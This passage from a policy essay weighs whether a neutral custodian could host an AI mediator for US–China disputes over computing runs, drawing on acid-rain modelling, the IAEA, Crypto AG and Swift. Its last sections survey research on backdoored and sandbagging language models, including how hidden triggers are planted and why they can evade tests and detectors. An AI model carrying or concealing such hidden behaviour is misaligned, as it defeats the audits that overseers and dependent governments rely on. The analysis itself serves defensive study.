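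The Reagan administration, which was cutting research budgets and distrusted scientific exchanges with the Soviet Union, ended government funding for American membership in the institute. The US National Academy of Sciences left at the end of 1982, and Britain's Royal Society withdrew at about the same time. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a private society, took over the American seat and raised money for it from other sources. The institute had less money, but most of its members stayed and it kept a link with American scientists.

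Having academies as members helped, because one learned society can replace another, whereas no private body can take the place of a government that leaves an international organization. A custodian whose members were national laboratories or academies might survive a quarrel with Washington in the same way, but those members could not promise that their governments would obey a finding.

The institute began its work on acid rain in 1983, just after the American withdrawal. Its model, RAINS (Regional Acidification Information and Simulation), linked four calculations: how much sulphur each country would emit, where the wind would carry it, how much damage it would do there, and what it would cost to emit less. The model measured damage against the critical load, the most acid an ecosystem can absorb without long-term harm. It could search for the cheapest set of national cuts that would meet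 a given target for reducing the excess over critical loads.

Before RAINS, governments usually agreed to cut emissions by the same proportion, as in a 1985 protocol that committed them to reduce sulphur emissions by 30 per cent. Equal cuts waste money because a tonne of sulphur from one power station may fall on sensitive Scandinavian lakes, while a tonne from another may fall on soil that can neutralise it. For the new protocol, signed in Oslo in June 1994, negotiators started from a RAINS calculation of the cuts needed to close the gap between acid deposits and critical loads by 60 per cent, which gave each country a different target.

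The model assigned larger cuts to countries where cutting was cheap, so a government that exaggerated its costs could hope for an easier target. Several checks made this harder. Governments supplied or reviewed the figures for their own energy use and emissions, so no country had to accept foreign estimates for its power stations. The institute used a common method for costs, and an unusually high figure for standard equipment would stand out. National centres mapped the critical loads, and a Dutch centre combined the maps. A European monitoring programme with modelling centres in Oslo and Moscow calculated where sulphur travelled.

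A task force of government experts also compared RAINS with two other models, one from Imperial College London and one from the Stockholm Environment Institute. Agreement between the models suggested that the institute had not tilted the calculation, but it did not prove the data right, because all three used much of the same data. RAINS ran on an ordinary personal computer, and governments could try it themselves.

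In the negotiations that followed, several countries promised smaller or later cuts than the calculation called for. Britain agreed to cut its emissions by 50 per cent from their 1980 level by 2000, 70 per cent by 2005 and 80 per cent by 2010. The model provided a starting point, and a government that disliked its number could argue for a different one. Few governments would have accepted the model's results as binding.

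An international institute in a neutral country both built and held RAINS. Neither bloc had built the model and then handed it over, so the institute did not have to overcome suspicion about its origin. For a mediating AI, RAINS is therefore closer to a precedent for joint development than for neutral custody of one side's system. Joint development of an AI would cost much more than writing a program for a personal computer.

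### The IAEA and Palantir

The IAEA receives government reports, satellite photographs, measurements from its own inspectors and tips from intelligence services. Between 2015 and 2018 it rebuilt the software that handles this information in a programme called MOSAIC (Modernization of Safeguards Information Technology). According to the agency, the programme cost about €41 million and produced more than twenty applications, for tasks ranging from planning inspections to storing their results.

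Palantir sells software that combines large collections of data and shows how people, places and events in them are connected. Its early investors included a venture fund that the CIA set up, and it has worked for the American and Israeli armed forces. In July 2018 Bloomberg, citing IAEA documents, reported that Palantir's software was at the analytical core of MOSAIC, the IAEA's own programme, and that it helped the agency plan inspections at short notice. Palantir appears to have supplied an important component of MOSAIC, but published accounts leave unclear exactly which functions depend on Palantir's software.

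On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared that Iran was violating its safeguards obligations, and Israel began bombing Iran the next day. Commentators sympathetic to Iran then claimed that the case against Tehran was based on guesses about Iranian intentions from "Palantir's Mosaic", and that the agency had presented those guesses as findings.

Iranian officials complained mostly about people. The foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, accused the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, of obscuring the fact that the agency had closed its questions about Iran's past work a decade earlier. Officials and media close to the state also accused the agency of passing confidential information to Israel, a claim outsiders have not been able to confirm. Iran then suspended cooperation and kept inspectors away from the bombed sites.

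The commentators' version does not fit the main evidence. The board acted on a report about three undeclared sites where, according to the agency, inspectors had collected samples containing particles of man-made uranium. Software that draws links between names may have helped to choose the sites, and some of the leads came from documents that Israel had taken from Tehran in 2018, but the software could not have produced the uranium in the samples.

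Grossi answered the claim at the UN in October 2025. Citizen Portal's *Grossi* (2025), a machine-generated summary of the meeting, quotes him as denying that the agency blindly follows "some mysterious AI platform". He said that AI helps filter and order scientific publications, industrial data and other open sources, and that inspectors draw the conclusions. According to the summary, he denied that Palantir's product replaces inspections, which is narrower than denying that the agency uses it.

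His denial seems right about the uranium samples, but it does not answer every reasonable worry. Software that ranks 10,000 documents affects which ones an analyst reads. If it persistently ranked evidence about one country too high, that country would get more inspections, even if the inspectors were entirely honest about what they found. Iran could not easily check for this, because the agency cannot let one government explore a system full of confidential information about others, and it has good reason not to reveal how it picks sites.

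Palantir's role was public from 2018, and Iran kept admitting inspectors under the nuclear deal for more than two years after that. Iran had many reasons for its later break with the agency, above all the bombing. The software's origin looks more like a grievance raised when it became useful than a cause of the break. A custodian of an American mediating AI should expect the same. Beijing might work with the system for years without complaint, then object to its origin after an unwelcome finding.

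### What the comparison suggests

| | MIT mining model | RAINS | IAEA software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who built it | An American university | An institute with members from both blocs | The agency, with Palantir's software |
| What a sceptical government could see | The assumptions and the method | The method, and its own data | Very little |
| How it could test the results | Change an input and run the model again | Run the model, or compare it with two others | It could not |
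| Whether the inputs were secret | Mostly not | Mostly not | Many were |
| What an unwelcome result could cost | A share of profits that might never exist | New equipment for power stations | Sanctions, or a pretext for an attack |
| Who could overrule the results | The negotiators | The negotiators | The agency's staff and board |

In each of these cases, governments remained aware of a tool's origin even when an international body used it. The UN never took custody of the MIT model, which stayed in American hands, and developing countries used it because they could inspect how it worked. The IAEA had much firmer control of its software, but critics still called the software Palantir's.

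These three cases cannot separate the effect of openness from that of low stakes, because the tools that governments could test were also the ones with low stakes. If the MIT model had been used to decide whether India faced sanctions, Indian officials might have found its 200 adjustable inputs much less reassuring. Still, openness probably helped. Samarasan (1990), in *Negotiation as Discovery and Design*, draws on earlier research to list the conditions under which models help resolve disputes. All the parties should accept the use of a model, understand it at some level, and feel that they own the process. Otherwise there may be a "battle of the printout", in which each side brings its own model and attacks the other's.

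A disputed computing run has almost none of the advantages that the seabed talks had. The logs are secret, one side knows the answer and may be hiding it, and the result is an accusation. The MIT model's users were estimating the profits of an industry that did not exist, so there were no records to falsify.

### Conditions that an AI model could still meet

Nobody can read a large AI model the way a delegate could read a list of costs, because no single weight stands for the price of nickel or the importance of a sudden rise in power use. But some of what made the older tools acceptable does not depend on reading them.

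Both governments could test the mediator on cases with known answers before any dispute began. Suppose each supplied logs from 100 of its own data centres that had done no secret training, and the mediator wrongly reported a breach in three of the American cases and twelve of the Chinese ones. If the model treated both countries alike, a gap that large would arise by chance only about once or twice in a hundred trials. Beijing would have good evidence of bias, and the developer could try to correct it. The parties would have to use old or artificial logs, since current ones would reveal the secrets the mediator is meant to protect.

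Assessors could test the software by changing one feature of a log that ought not to matter, such as the file format or the language of the operators' notes, and checking whether the finding changes. If translating the notes into Chinese turned "no breach" into "breach", the assessors could see the problem without understanding the model's weights. Such tests can reveal an unintended bias, but a developer who had planted a hidden trigger would presumably choose one that testers were unlikely to find.

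A custodian could also compare rival models. The task force on acid rain had three models, and the Seabed Authority got useful answers even from the owners of a model it could not open. A custodian could run an American and a Chinese system on the same practice cases and compare their outputs for the same few quantities, such as the number of chips working together and the hours they ran. If those quantities matched but the verdicts differed, the parties would know that they were arguing about the meaning of "training".

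Samarasan's most useful advice may be to give negotiators a simple model that they can follow, linked to a detailed one that they cannot. Before a dispute, the mediating AI could similarly help write a short program that flags a training run from a handful of measurements. Engineers from both countries could read every line, argue about the thresholds and run it on their own machines. In a dispute, the program would produce the finding, so it would matter much less that an American model had written the first draft. This would work only for questions that a short program could answer, and a state that knew the thresholds could try to stay just below them.

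It is easier to give both governments ownership of the process. Nyhart's team in Massachusetts chose the standard case for the mining model, but European governments put their own figures into RAINS. The two governments could write a mediator's standing instructions and choose its practice cases together. They could also keep the right to reject a result, as the negotiators in Oslo did, by treating a finding as grounds for an inspection rather than as a verdict. Beijing would risk less by accepting such a mediator, although Washington might reasonably complain that it had gained less.

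It would be harder to give both sides enough time to get used to the mediating AI. About eleven years passed between the start of work on RAINS and the Oslo protocol, and governments spent much of that period getting used to the model. If the custodian kept the mediating AI unchanged for even a fraction of that time so that both sides could learn how it behaves, it would fall far behind the models that each government could consult at home.

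## How a custodian or its host state can be captured

The keys and tests that protect a mediating AI do little good if one party controls its custodian or host state. A party could capture either one through secret ownership, infiltration, legal pressure, sanctions, withholding money, controlling who may enter the country, or force. Governments have used all of these methods against neutral companies, international organizations or mediators.

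### Secret ownership: Crypto AG

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that made machines for encrypting messages. In 1951 its founder, Boris Hagelin, reached what the National Security Archive (2020) calls a "gentlemen's understanding" with American intelligence. According to a Washington Post investigation, also published in the Daily Herald as *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*, he agreed to sell his best machines only to countries that Washington approved. In 1970 the CIA and the West German foreign intelligence service, the BND, bought the company for about $5.75 million. A Liechtenstein law firm hid the purchase behind shell companies, and only one member of the new board knew of the CIA's involvement.

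More than 120 countries bought the cipher machines, among them Iran, India, Pakistan and the Vatican. Friendly governments got secure models, and the rest got rigged ones that produced characters that looked random but repeated often enough for code-breakers at the US National Security Agency (NSA) to find the pattern. At times, about 40 per cent of the foreign government messages that the agency decoded came from these machines.

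During the Iran hostage crisis, the operation also let American intelligence read Iran's messages, and Algeria, which was mediating, apparently used Crypto machines as well. The escrow still worked because both sides could check its release condition, but a mediator that advised each government on what to concede would have been much more vulnerable.

The Germans left the operation in the early 1990s, and the CIA sold off the company's assets in 2018. Journalists exposed the operation in February 2020, and the GPDel, the Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services, then investigated. Its report, *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), describes how little the host state's government knew. From autumn 1993 the Swiss foreign intelligence service had reliable information that foreign agencies owned the company and that it exported weak machines. The service set out to break the weak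 machines' codes itself, and later did so with American consent. Nobody in the service told a defence minister until 2019 that American intelligence controlled the company. The committee concluded that the Swiss authorities shared responsibility for the company's activities.

The Swiss police tried to find Crypto's owners. Iran had jailed a Crypto salesman, Hans Bühler, for nine months on suspicion of spying, and the press took up his case after the company dismissed him in 1993. The following year the police questioned Bühler and 20 other employees, former employees and directors, but only two could describe any alleged tampering. The police traced the ownership as far as a Liechtenstein foundation with West German capital and gave up in 1995. By then the Swiss intelligence service had known for more than a year who the owners were.

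Experts quoted by Swissinfo disagree about whether this breached Swiss neutrality. The international lawyer Oliver Diggelmann sees a clear violation, while the political scientist Laurent Goetschel thinks the question matters only if the authorities knew. A government whose secrets had leaked would be harmed whether or not they knew.

The Soviet Union and China suspected that Crypto AG had ties to the West, so they never bought from it. The Swiss government did, but apparently received only secure machines. GPDel thinks this was partly because the government could inspect the devices and influence their design, which GPDel considers possible only with suppliers that develop and build in Switzerland. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020) adds, however, that another Swiss manufacturer, which the broadcaster SRF identified as Omnisec, sold insecure equipment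 to Swiss federal agencies, including the intelligence services.

A custodian in Switzerland would have to buy its AI chips abroad, so it would be worse placed than the Swiss government was. A party could capture the custodian by owning the company that supplies its tamper sensors or maintains its cooling system, even if it didn't own the custodian itself.

### Law and sanctions: Swift

Swift is a cooperative under Belgian law that carries payment messages between more than 11,000 banks and companies. It describes itself as a "neutral utility" with no authority to decide on sanctions, but governments have used the law to read its records and to make it cut off customers.

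Shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury began to demand Swift's records to trace terrorists' money. According to Swift's *Terrorist Finance Tracking Program*, these orders applied to messages at its American operating centre. Swift (2007) explains that its European and American centres both processed the messages in case one failed, so the orders covered far more than American payments. A transfer from Paris to Madrid, for example, left a copy in the United States.

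Newspapers revealed the programme in June 2006. That September, the Belgian data protection regulator found that Swift had broken Belgian law by obeying the Americans, according to The Register's *US violated world's privacy with secret SWIFT checks* (2006). Two years later, Swift (2008) reported that the same regulator had concluded that the company had complied with Belgian law and had been obliged to obey the American orders. A custodian with sites in two countries could also face legal duties that seemed to conflict, and wait years to learn whether it had acted lawfully.

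Swift's board responded by approving a new data centre in Switzerland, partly to "overcome data protection concerns", according to Swift's *Distributed messaging topology enables multiple processing zones*. From the beginning of 2010, messages between European banks stayed in Europe. But on 1 August that year an agreement between the European Union and the United States came into force, which allowed the Treasury to request data from Swift's European centre too. The EU had negotiated the terms, and certain euro payments were excluded, but the move had kept the rest beyond the Treasury's reach for only about seven months. American intelligence may have had access to the data throughout. Data Center Dynamics' *Local police brought in to protect Swiss SWIFT data center* cites reports from 2013 that the NSA had the European centres under surveillance.

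In March 2012 Swift also disconnected some 30 Iranian banks because of EU sanctions, which its chief executive called an "extraordinary and unprecedented step", according to DW's *SWIFT cuts off Iranian banks* (2012). Many of them returned in 2016 after the EU lifted its sanctions on them. In November 2018 Swift suspended some Iranian banks again, this time without an EU order. The Trump administration had just restored American sanctions and warned that Swift could become a target, while EU law forbade European companies to comply with those sanctions. Swift said it had acted in the interest of the wider financial system.

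In 2022 and 2025 Swift disconnected Russian banks, again on EU orders. Russia's central bank belonged to a forum where central banks share information about Swift's oversight, but membership gave it no power to stop the disconnections. A seat on a custodian's board might protect Beijing just as little if the host state changed its law.

The United States can also put pressure on companies and people in countries where its courts have no authority. In October 2026 the US Treasury threatened to punish any bank in the world that dealt with sanctioned Iranian banks, and it had already acted against one bank in the United Arab Emirates and one in Türkiye, according to the Greek news site Newsbeast's *Οι ΗΠΑ απειλούν με κυρώσεις όποιον χρηματοοικονομικό οργανισμό συναλλάσσεται με το Ιράν*. In 2025 Washington imposed sanctions on the prosecutor and several judges of the International Criminal Court,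 which sits in The Hague. One judge described losing his accounts with American companies such as Amazon. If a mediating AI found against Washington, the custodian's director and bank could face similar treatment.

### Money

The United States and China would supply more than two-fifths of a UN custodian's core funding. Early in 2026 the United States owed a little over $2 billion to the UN's regular budget, including that year's bill, by far the largest debt of any member. China pays in full, but in recent years it has often paid late in the year, which also leaves the UN short of cash. A member that owes two years' contributions can lose its vote in the General Assembly, but a permanent member keeps its veto in the Security Council.

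States have sometimes got their way with an international organization by withholding money or threatening to. In September 1982 the IAEA's general conference rejected the credentials of the Israeli delegation. The United States walked out, held back some of its dues, and returned the following year after the agency had confirmed that Israel was still a full member. In 2002 the United States wanted to remove José Bustani, the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, who had been encouraging Iraq to join. Membership would have opened Iraq to his inspectors. The United States paid 22 per cent of the organization's budget and raised the prospect of withholding its share. Member states voted 48 to 7 to dismiss him, with 43 abstentions. An international tribunal ruled in 2003 that the dismissal was unlawful, but his successor was already in office.

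Pressure from a major funder does not always work. The United States stopped paying UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, in 2011 after its members admitted Palestine. UNESCO lost more than a fifth of its budget, but Palestine is still a member. Those members had taken a public position they cared about, whereas many governments were content to abstain in the 2002 vote that removed José Bustani as head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Pressure on a custodian would probably look more like the Bustani case. The United States could ask for a new director, or for a month's delay to save money, without having to demand a false finding.

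### Control of entry

The UN's headquarters is in New York, so the United States decides who can get there. A 1947 agreement requires it to issue visas promptly to national representatives and others on UN business, and not to obstruct their travel. The US government claims a national security exception, which the UN's lawyers have disputed.

In 1988 the United States refused a visa to Yasser Arafat, the leader of the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), and the UN General Assembly moved its debate on Palestine to Geneva so that he could speak. In 2025 the United States denied or revoked the visas of the Palestinian president, Mahmoud Abbas, and about 80 other officials. The Assembly voted 145 to 5 to let Abbas speak by video.

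A custodian would need people on site, because a Chinese engineer cannot inspect a broken tamper seal from Beijing. The host state could obstruct inspectors without refusing anyone, for example by issuing visas to Americans in one week and to Chinese in eight. Equipment also has to cross the border, and Harack and colleagues note that a host state can limit both the staff and the machines that reach a site.

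If the custodian were in New York, the United States, one of the parties, would control who could reach it. Geneva or Vienna would be better, but a European host might still turn away a Chinese engineer because American intelligence had called him a spy. The host might sometimes be right to do so, but China would have no way of telling when.

### Force: the strikes on Qatar

Two countries attacked Qatar in 2025 while it was mediating in the Middle East. On 23 June Iran fired missiles at Al Udeid, the American air base there, after the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. On 9 September Israel bombed a building in Doha where Hamas leaders were meeting to discuss an American ceasefire proposal. The attack killed five members of Hamas and a Qatari security officer, but the senior negotiators survived.

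Both countries attacked Qatar because of what was on its territory, and neither seems to have been trying to control it. A facility that held an American model and the records of China's computing industry could become a target for the same reason, especially if one side believed the other was about to seize it.

Qatar kept mediating after the strike, and Israel and Hamas agreed to a ceasefire in October. By then Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had apologised for the strike, and Trump had signed an order committing the United States to treat an armed attack on Qatar as a threat to its own security. The order probably made Qatar safer, but it also made Qatar more dependent on Washington. If a host state needed military protection for a mediating AI, a guarantee from either party to the dispute would itself be a form of capture.

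After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, Iran retaliated against other Gulf states allied with the United States, Newsbeast reports. This matters for the choice of site because the Gulf states are among the countries most eager to host large AI data centres.

### A quiet request for the records

Secret capture is more dangerous than force, visa refusals or unpaid bills, which are easy to see. The remedies therefore have to work against secret capture above all.

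Suppose the mediator is in Switzerland and has found no breach in the disputed computing run. An American official thinks the mediator missed something and offers a contact in the Swiss intelligence service intelligence in return for the session records, which include the Chinese logs. No court is involved, and the service does not tell its minister. A Chinese official could make the same request in a country that depended on Chinese trade.

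#### Headquarters agreements

A headquarters agreement is a treaty in which a host state grants an international organization immunities and protected premises. The UN's premises and archives are inviolable, meaning the host's police and courts may not search or seize them. If the IAEA kept the AI's logs at a Swiss site with the same protection, it could lawfully refuse a Swiss court order for them. The Swiss government would not have this protection if it ran the site itself, since it cannot make a treaty with its own courts.

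The agreement would do much less against a secret request. Earlier Swiss ministers did not know about Crypto AG, and a minister could likewise assure Beijing in good faith that Switzerland was keeping its word while the intelligence service was breaking it. Inviolable premises may not keep conversations private. The IAEA's premises were inviolable, but in December 2004 the Washington Post reported that the Bush administration had intercepted dozens of phone calls between the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, and Iranian diplomats, and was searching them for material that might help remove him.

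A treaty between an international organization and its host state is also difficult to enforce. In 1987 the US Congress passed a law to close the PLO's observer mission to the UN. In April 1988 the International Court of Justice advised that the United States had to submit the dispute to arbitration under its agreement with the UN, but the US government refused. The mission stayed open because one of the host's own courts, a federal court in New York, ruled that the law did not apply to it.

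#### Data embassies

Estonia keeps copies of its most important government registers in a data centre in Luxembourg. Under a 2017 agreement between the two countries, Luxembourg treats the site much like an embassy, and Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonia's consent. The aim is to let Estonia keep governing if an enemy destroys its computers or occupies its territory.

Estonia keeps copies of its registers in Luxembourg to guard against its enemies. Luxembourg is its ally in the EU and NATO and has little reason to read the registers. If Luxembourg did break the agreement, Estonia would still have the originals and could move the copies elsewhere. Beijing would be guarding against the host itself, and could not get its secrets back if the host broke the agreement.

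Saudi Arabia has proposed a broader arrangement in its draft Global AI Hub Law, which the communications regulator published for comment in April 2025. The draft describes three kinds of hub. A foreign government could run its own data centre on Saudi soil, or a company could run one under an agreement with a foreign government. A Saudi provider could also host customers' data under the law of a chosen foreign state, and Saudi authorities would help carry out that state's court orders.

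Hosting a mediating AI in Saudi Arabia under a foreign state's law could defeat the purpose of neutral custody. If the foreign state were the United States, an American court order for the Chinese logs would take effect in Saudi Arabia. If it were Switzerland, two governments could hand over the records instead of one, because the Swiss would have legal authority over them and the Saudis would control the land under the machines.

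A more useful feature of the embassy model is that an embassy's own state guards the inside. Harack and colleagues suggest that a verification site could have local control of this kind. If American and Chinese guards each held one of two doors, one behind the other, Swiss agents could not reach the machines without both governments noticing. The host could still monitor signals leaving the building or break in openly.

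#### Several sites

Putting copies of the system in several countries protects it from a shutdown but gives more people a chance to leak the records. Suppose, for illustration, that the host states act independently, and that each has a 10 per cent chance of secretly handing over whatever is at its site and a separate 10 per cent chance of closing the site.

| Arrangement | Chance that a party secretly gets the full records | Chance that both parties lose the records |
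|---|---|---|
| One site | 10 per cent | 10 per cent |
| Three sites with a full copy each | 27 per cent | 0.1 per cent |
| Three sites with one share each, any two of which restore the records | 2.8 per cent | 2.8 per cent |

Swift's original design resembled the second row. It kept full copies in two places for reliability, and the Treasury needed access to only one. Its present design still has some of this weakness. According to Swift's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a message between a European and an American bank goes to all three of its centres.

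Splitting the records, an established technique in cryptography, is clearly better than copying them because a single share reveals nothing. The American official would need contacts in two intelligence services, but a government that could pressure one host could perhaps pressure another, so the true risk is probably higher than 2.8 per cent. Splitting protects the records only in storage, because the model has to read the logs somewhere, and while it does, one host has all of them on its territory.

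#### Wiping the machines

The right to wipe the machines would not protect Beijing against a secret request, because by the time Beijing learned of it, the Swiss service would already have its copy. Automatic deletion at the end of every session would be more useful, because an official who asked the next morning would find nothing to take.

However, deletion also destroys evidence. GPDel found that the Swiss intelligence service had destroyed correspondence with foreign partner services between 2011 and 2014, against its own rules, and that nobody could guarantee that all the important documents in the Crypto AG case had survived. If Beijing later suspected a leak, it could not tell from an empty archive whether the custodian had been honest. The custodian could instead delete the submissions but keep a log of every time anyone opened them, and send each entry to both capitals as it was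 made.

With automatic deletion, the American official would have to ask before the session so that the Swiss service could tap the machines in time. Data is exposed while a computer processes it, even if it is encrypted the rest of the time. Swift, for instance, decrypts some messages in its central systems to check them. Confidential computing would reduce this exposure, though perhaps not against a state that could access the hardware. Still, tapping a machine would mean getting past the sensors and two sets of guards, which is far harder than copying a file, and the tap would have to work the first time.

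### Whether hosting gives a state power

Harack and colleagues say in a footnote that hosting a neutral data centre gives a state little power, but they set aside worries about the information the facility processes. Their remaining concern is that a host might threaten to shut the facility down to win concessions.

A host state probably has little leverage over a facility that only checks compliance, because the parties can repeat a test elsewhere. If Switzerland demanded lower tariffs in exchange for keeping the site open, Washington and Beijing would lose some time and money by moving it, but both would want to move it.

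The histories of Crypto AG and Swift suggest that even an apparently technical service can be worth more than this to a host. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* notes the committee's finding that reading other countries' messages gave Switzerland useful intelligence to exchange with foreign services, which strengthened its position. The EU gained a powerful sanction because Swift is a Belgian company. Iranian and Russian banks could not easily find another service that reached as many partners, whereas two great powers could build a second checking facility.

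A host would gain much more from a mediator that advises on a negotiation. Suppose that Washington and Beijing are discussing how much notice a state must give before a large training run. Washington wants as much as possible but would settle for 20 days, and Beijing wants as little as possible but would accept 60. Each has told its limit only to the mediator. Both would prefer any figure from 20 to 60 to no agreement, and they might settle at about 40. If Washington learned Beijing's limit, it could hold out for nearly 60. A host that read this limit in the mediator's memory could offer it to Washington in return for a licence to import chips, shifting the outcome by up to 20 days without changing the model or its advice.

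A threat to shut down the site would also be stronger, since closing it or wiping the machines could set the parties back by months. Copying the memory to several sites would remove that threat, but each full copy would give another host the chance to read it. Splitting the memory would keep it safe between sessions, but the shares would have to be brought together, and so exposed, each time the talks resumed.

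The host may also care about the result. A limit on training would affect Singapore's data centres, for example, and rules on chip exports would affect its trade. Singapore would have little to gain by interfering with a checking facility, which would apply rules the parties had already made, but a mediator would help write those rules. Even if Singapore favoured neither Washington nor Beijing, it could prefer some agreements to others, and it would have a reason to find out how the talks were going.

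## Whether a custodian can find what the developer built in

Even if nobody captures the custodian or its host, and the model reading the Chinese logs in Switzerland is exactly the one the American developer delivered, Beijing could still fear that the developer had trained it to find against China. Much therefore depends on the first half of the fourth premise, that the custodian can inspect the system.

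### Open slants and hidden behaviours

An open slant, such as treating unfamiliar log formats as suspicious, shows up in ordinary use, so enough practice cases will reveal it. A hidden behaviour appears only when the input contains a secret cue, such as a particular phrase or date. Without the cue, the model passes the same tests as a model that has no hidden behaviour.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested how well an AI investigator could find behaviours planted in a finished model. They trained 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter model to have one of 14 behaviours each, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, and not to admit it. The investigator questioned each version and made ten guesses at the behaviour. With ordinary questions it succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. It found a behaviour concerning animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring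 to users in only 17. The best extra tool, which automatically generated many varied prompts, raised overall success to 58 per cent. Tools for reading the model's internal activity generally helped less. The investigator also knew that every model had a planted behaviour, whereas a custodian would not know whether there was anything to find.

Practice cases include a rare cue only by luck. If the cue occurs in one of every 100,000 plausible logs, 1,000 practice logs have about a 1 per cent chance of including it, and the parties would need about 300,000 for a 95 per cent chance. If the cue is a long random string, no realistic number of practice logs would be enough.

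However, whoever planted the behaviour also has to get the cue into the evidence, which would be difficult in the disputed run. The logs come from Chinese machines, and both governments approve the question and the standing instructions. Unless Washington could influence what those machines record, it would need a cue that already occurs in their logs. If the cue occurred at many Chinese sites, practice logs would reveal the behaviour as they would any open slant, but if it occurred at very few, it would probably be missing when Washington wanted it.

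A mediator that reads free text from both sides during a negotiation would lack this protection, because an American official could type the cue. An American model that read American logs would lack it too, which is another reason to use the accuser's model.

### A proof that some hidden behaviours escape any practical test

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a program for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change a few insignificant digits in any application and get the decision it wants. The bank can test the program on thousands of past applications without finding anything wrong.

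Let h be the program that honest training would have produced and h′ the altered one. For any input x, the holder of the key can quickly compute a nearly identical input x′ for which h′ gives the opposite answer. The alteration is undetectable if no efficient procedure can tell h′ from h noticeably better than by guessing. A procedure is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, which rules out trying every possible key.

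The proof comes in two versions. One works for any classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, but only if the inspector is limited to giving the program inputs and seeing its answers. It relies on digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Without the key, the inspector cannot find even one input on which the program with the backdoor and the one without it give different answers. Even an inspector who has seen some doctored inputs cannot make a new one.

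The other version works against an inspector who has the complete weights and the training data. It covers only two simple learning methods, neither of which resembles how large language models are trained. Both versions assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time. Most cryptographers believe this, but nobody has proved it.

A mediating AI that answers "breach", "no breach" or "not enough evidence" is much closer to a classifier than to a chatbot, so the proof is relevant to it. The proof is most worrying for the form of custody that looked most plausible, in which the custodian runs a sealed copy and can only ask it questions. It does not settle whether a custodian with readable weights could find a hidden behaviour in a modern language model.

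*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) narrows the result further. If a behaviour entered the model only through the labels on its training examples, an inspector who has the weights can work out the rule behind the cue, using only as many labelled examples of the cue as the attacker did. The reasoning is that training a model on the rule is itself a way of learning the rule, so the inspector can repeat it. In experiments on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, every effective behaviour could be reconstructed.

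This would reassure a developer who feared that an outsider had slipped bad examples into its data. It would reassure Beijing much less, because Beijing suspects the developer. Kaneko's result does not cover behaviours planted through the weights or the random numbers used in training, both of which the developer controls. The inspector also needs examples of the cue beforehand. Kaneko notes that reconstructing the rule is a different task from noticing that a hidden behaviour exists.

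### What detectors have found

In 2024 researchers at Anthropic, an American AI company, published the "Sleeper Agents" experiments, in which models behaved normally until a cue appeared, such as a prompt that gave the year as 2024 instead of 2023. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), several kinds of safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Since then, researchers have made more progress on finding such behaviours than on removing them.

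The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, ran a programme called TrojAI to find hidden behaviours in finished models. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast, but it works best on small models and when the inspector has other models for comparison. A custodian would have one large model and probably nothing suitable to compare it with. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It remained more effective as models grew, but it needs far more computing.

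In one test on language models, four teams' detectors perfectly separated altered models from clean ones. When the programme tried the same detectors on altered models of a somewhat different kind, the results varied widely, and the worst detector did roughly as well as guessing. The programme did not test models with more than about seven billion parameters, and Reese and colleagues write that model sizes are growing faster than defences.

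Microsoft's scanner does not need to know the cue in advance. Models tend to memorise some of the examples that taught them a hidden behaviour, so the scanner extracts memorised text and checks whether any of it acts as a cue. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 altered models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, in tests on models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. With only 13 clean models, the actual rate of false alarms could be as high as about one in five.

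According to Microsoft, the scanner works best when the cue always produces the same response, as it would in a model that answered "breach" whenever it saw the cue. But "breach" is also a legitimate answer, so it might stand out less than the odd phrases researchers usually plant.

Two newer methods are promising but have important gaps. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) read part of the cue from the weights of all 14 small models tested, without running them. The method failed on models that had been altered to resist it. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a second model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts. They then look for prompts on which the two still differ, since the second model has had no chance to learn the hidden behaviour.

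Haselhorst and colleagues also tried this on political censorship in Chinese models. They ranked 518 groups of prompts by how suspicious they looked. The ranking for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 scored 0.54, where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random order scores 0.16. American officials would probably want such a test before accepting a Chinese mediator.

The method needs a reference model that everyone assumes is clean, but the reference can come from a different family of models. Even if two rivals distrust each other's models, a custodian might use a Chinese reference to examine a suspect American model, because Washington and Beijing are unlikely to have planted the same behaviour triggered by the same cue. However, two models from different countries will also differ for innocent reasons, and somebody would have to sort through the differences.

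The value of a clean scan depends heavily on the detection rate. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the American model has a hidden behaviour. If the scanner catches 88 per cent of such behaviours and raises no false alarms, a clean result cuts the chance to about 3 per cent. If it catches only 30 per cent, the chance falls to about 15 per cent. The 88 per cent figure comes from behaviours that researchers planted in small models, and nobody has published a detection rate for a large model that a capable state had tampered with.

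Blind trials have not supplied a guarantee that a custodian would find what the developer built in. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) had one team try to identify models that were deliberately underperforming in tests. It covered only ten models and states that it provides no quantitative guarantees.

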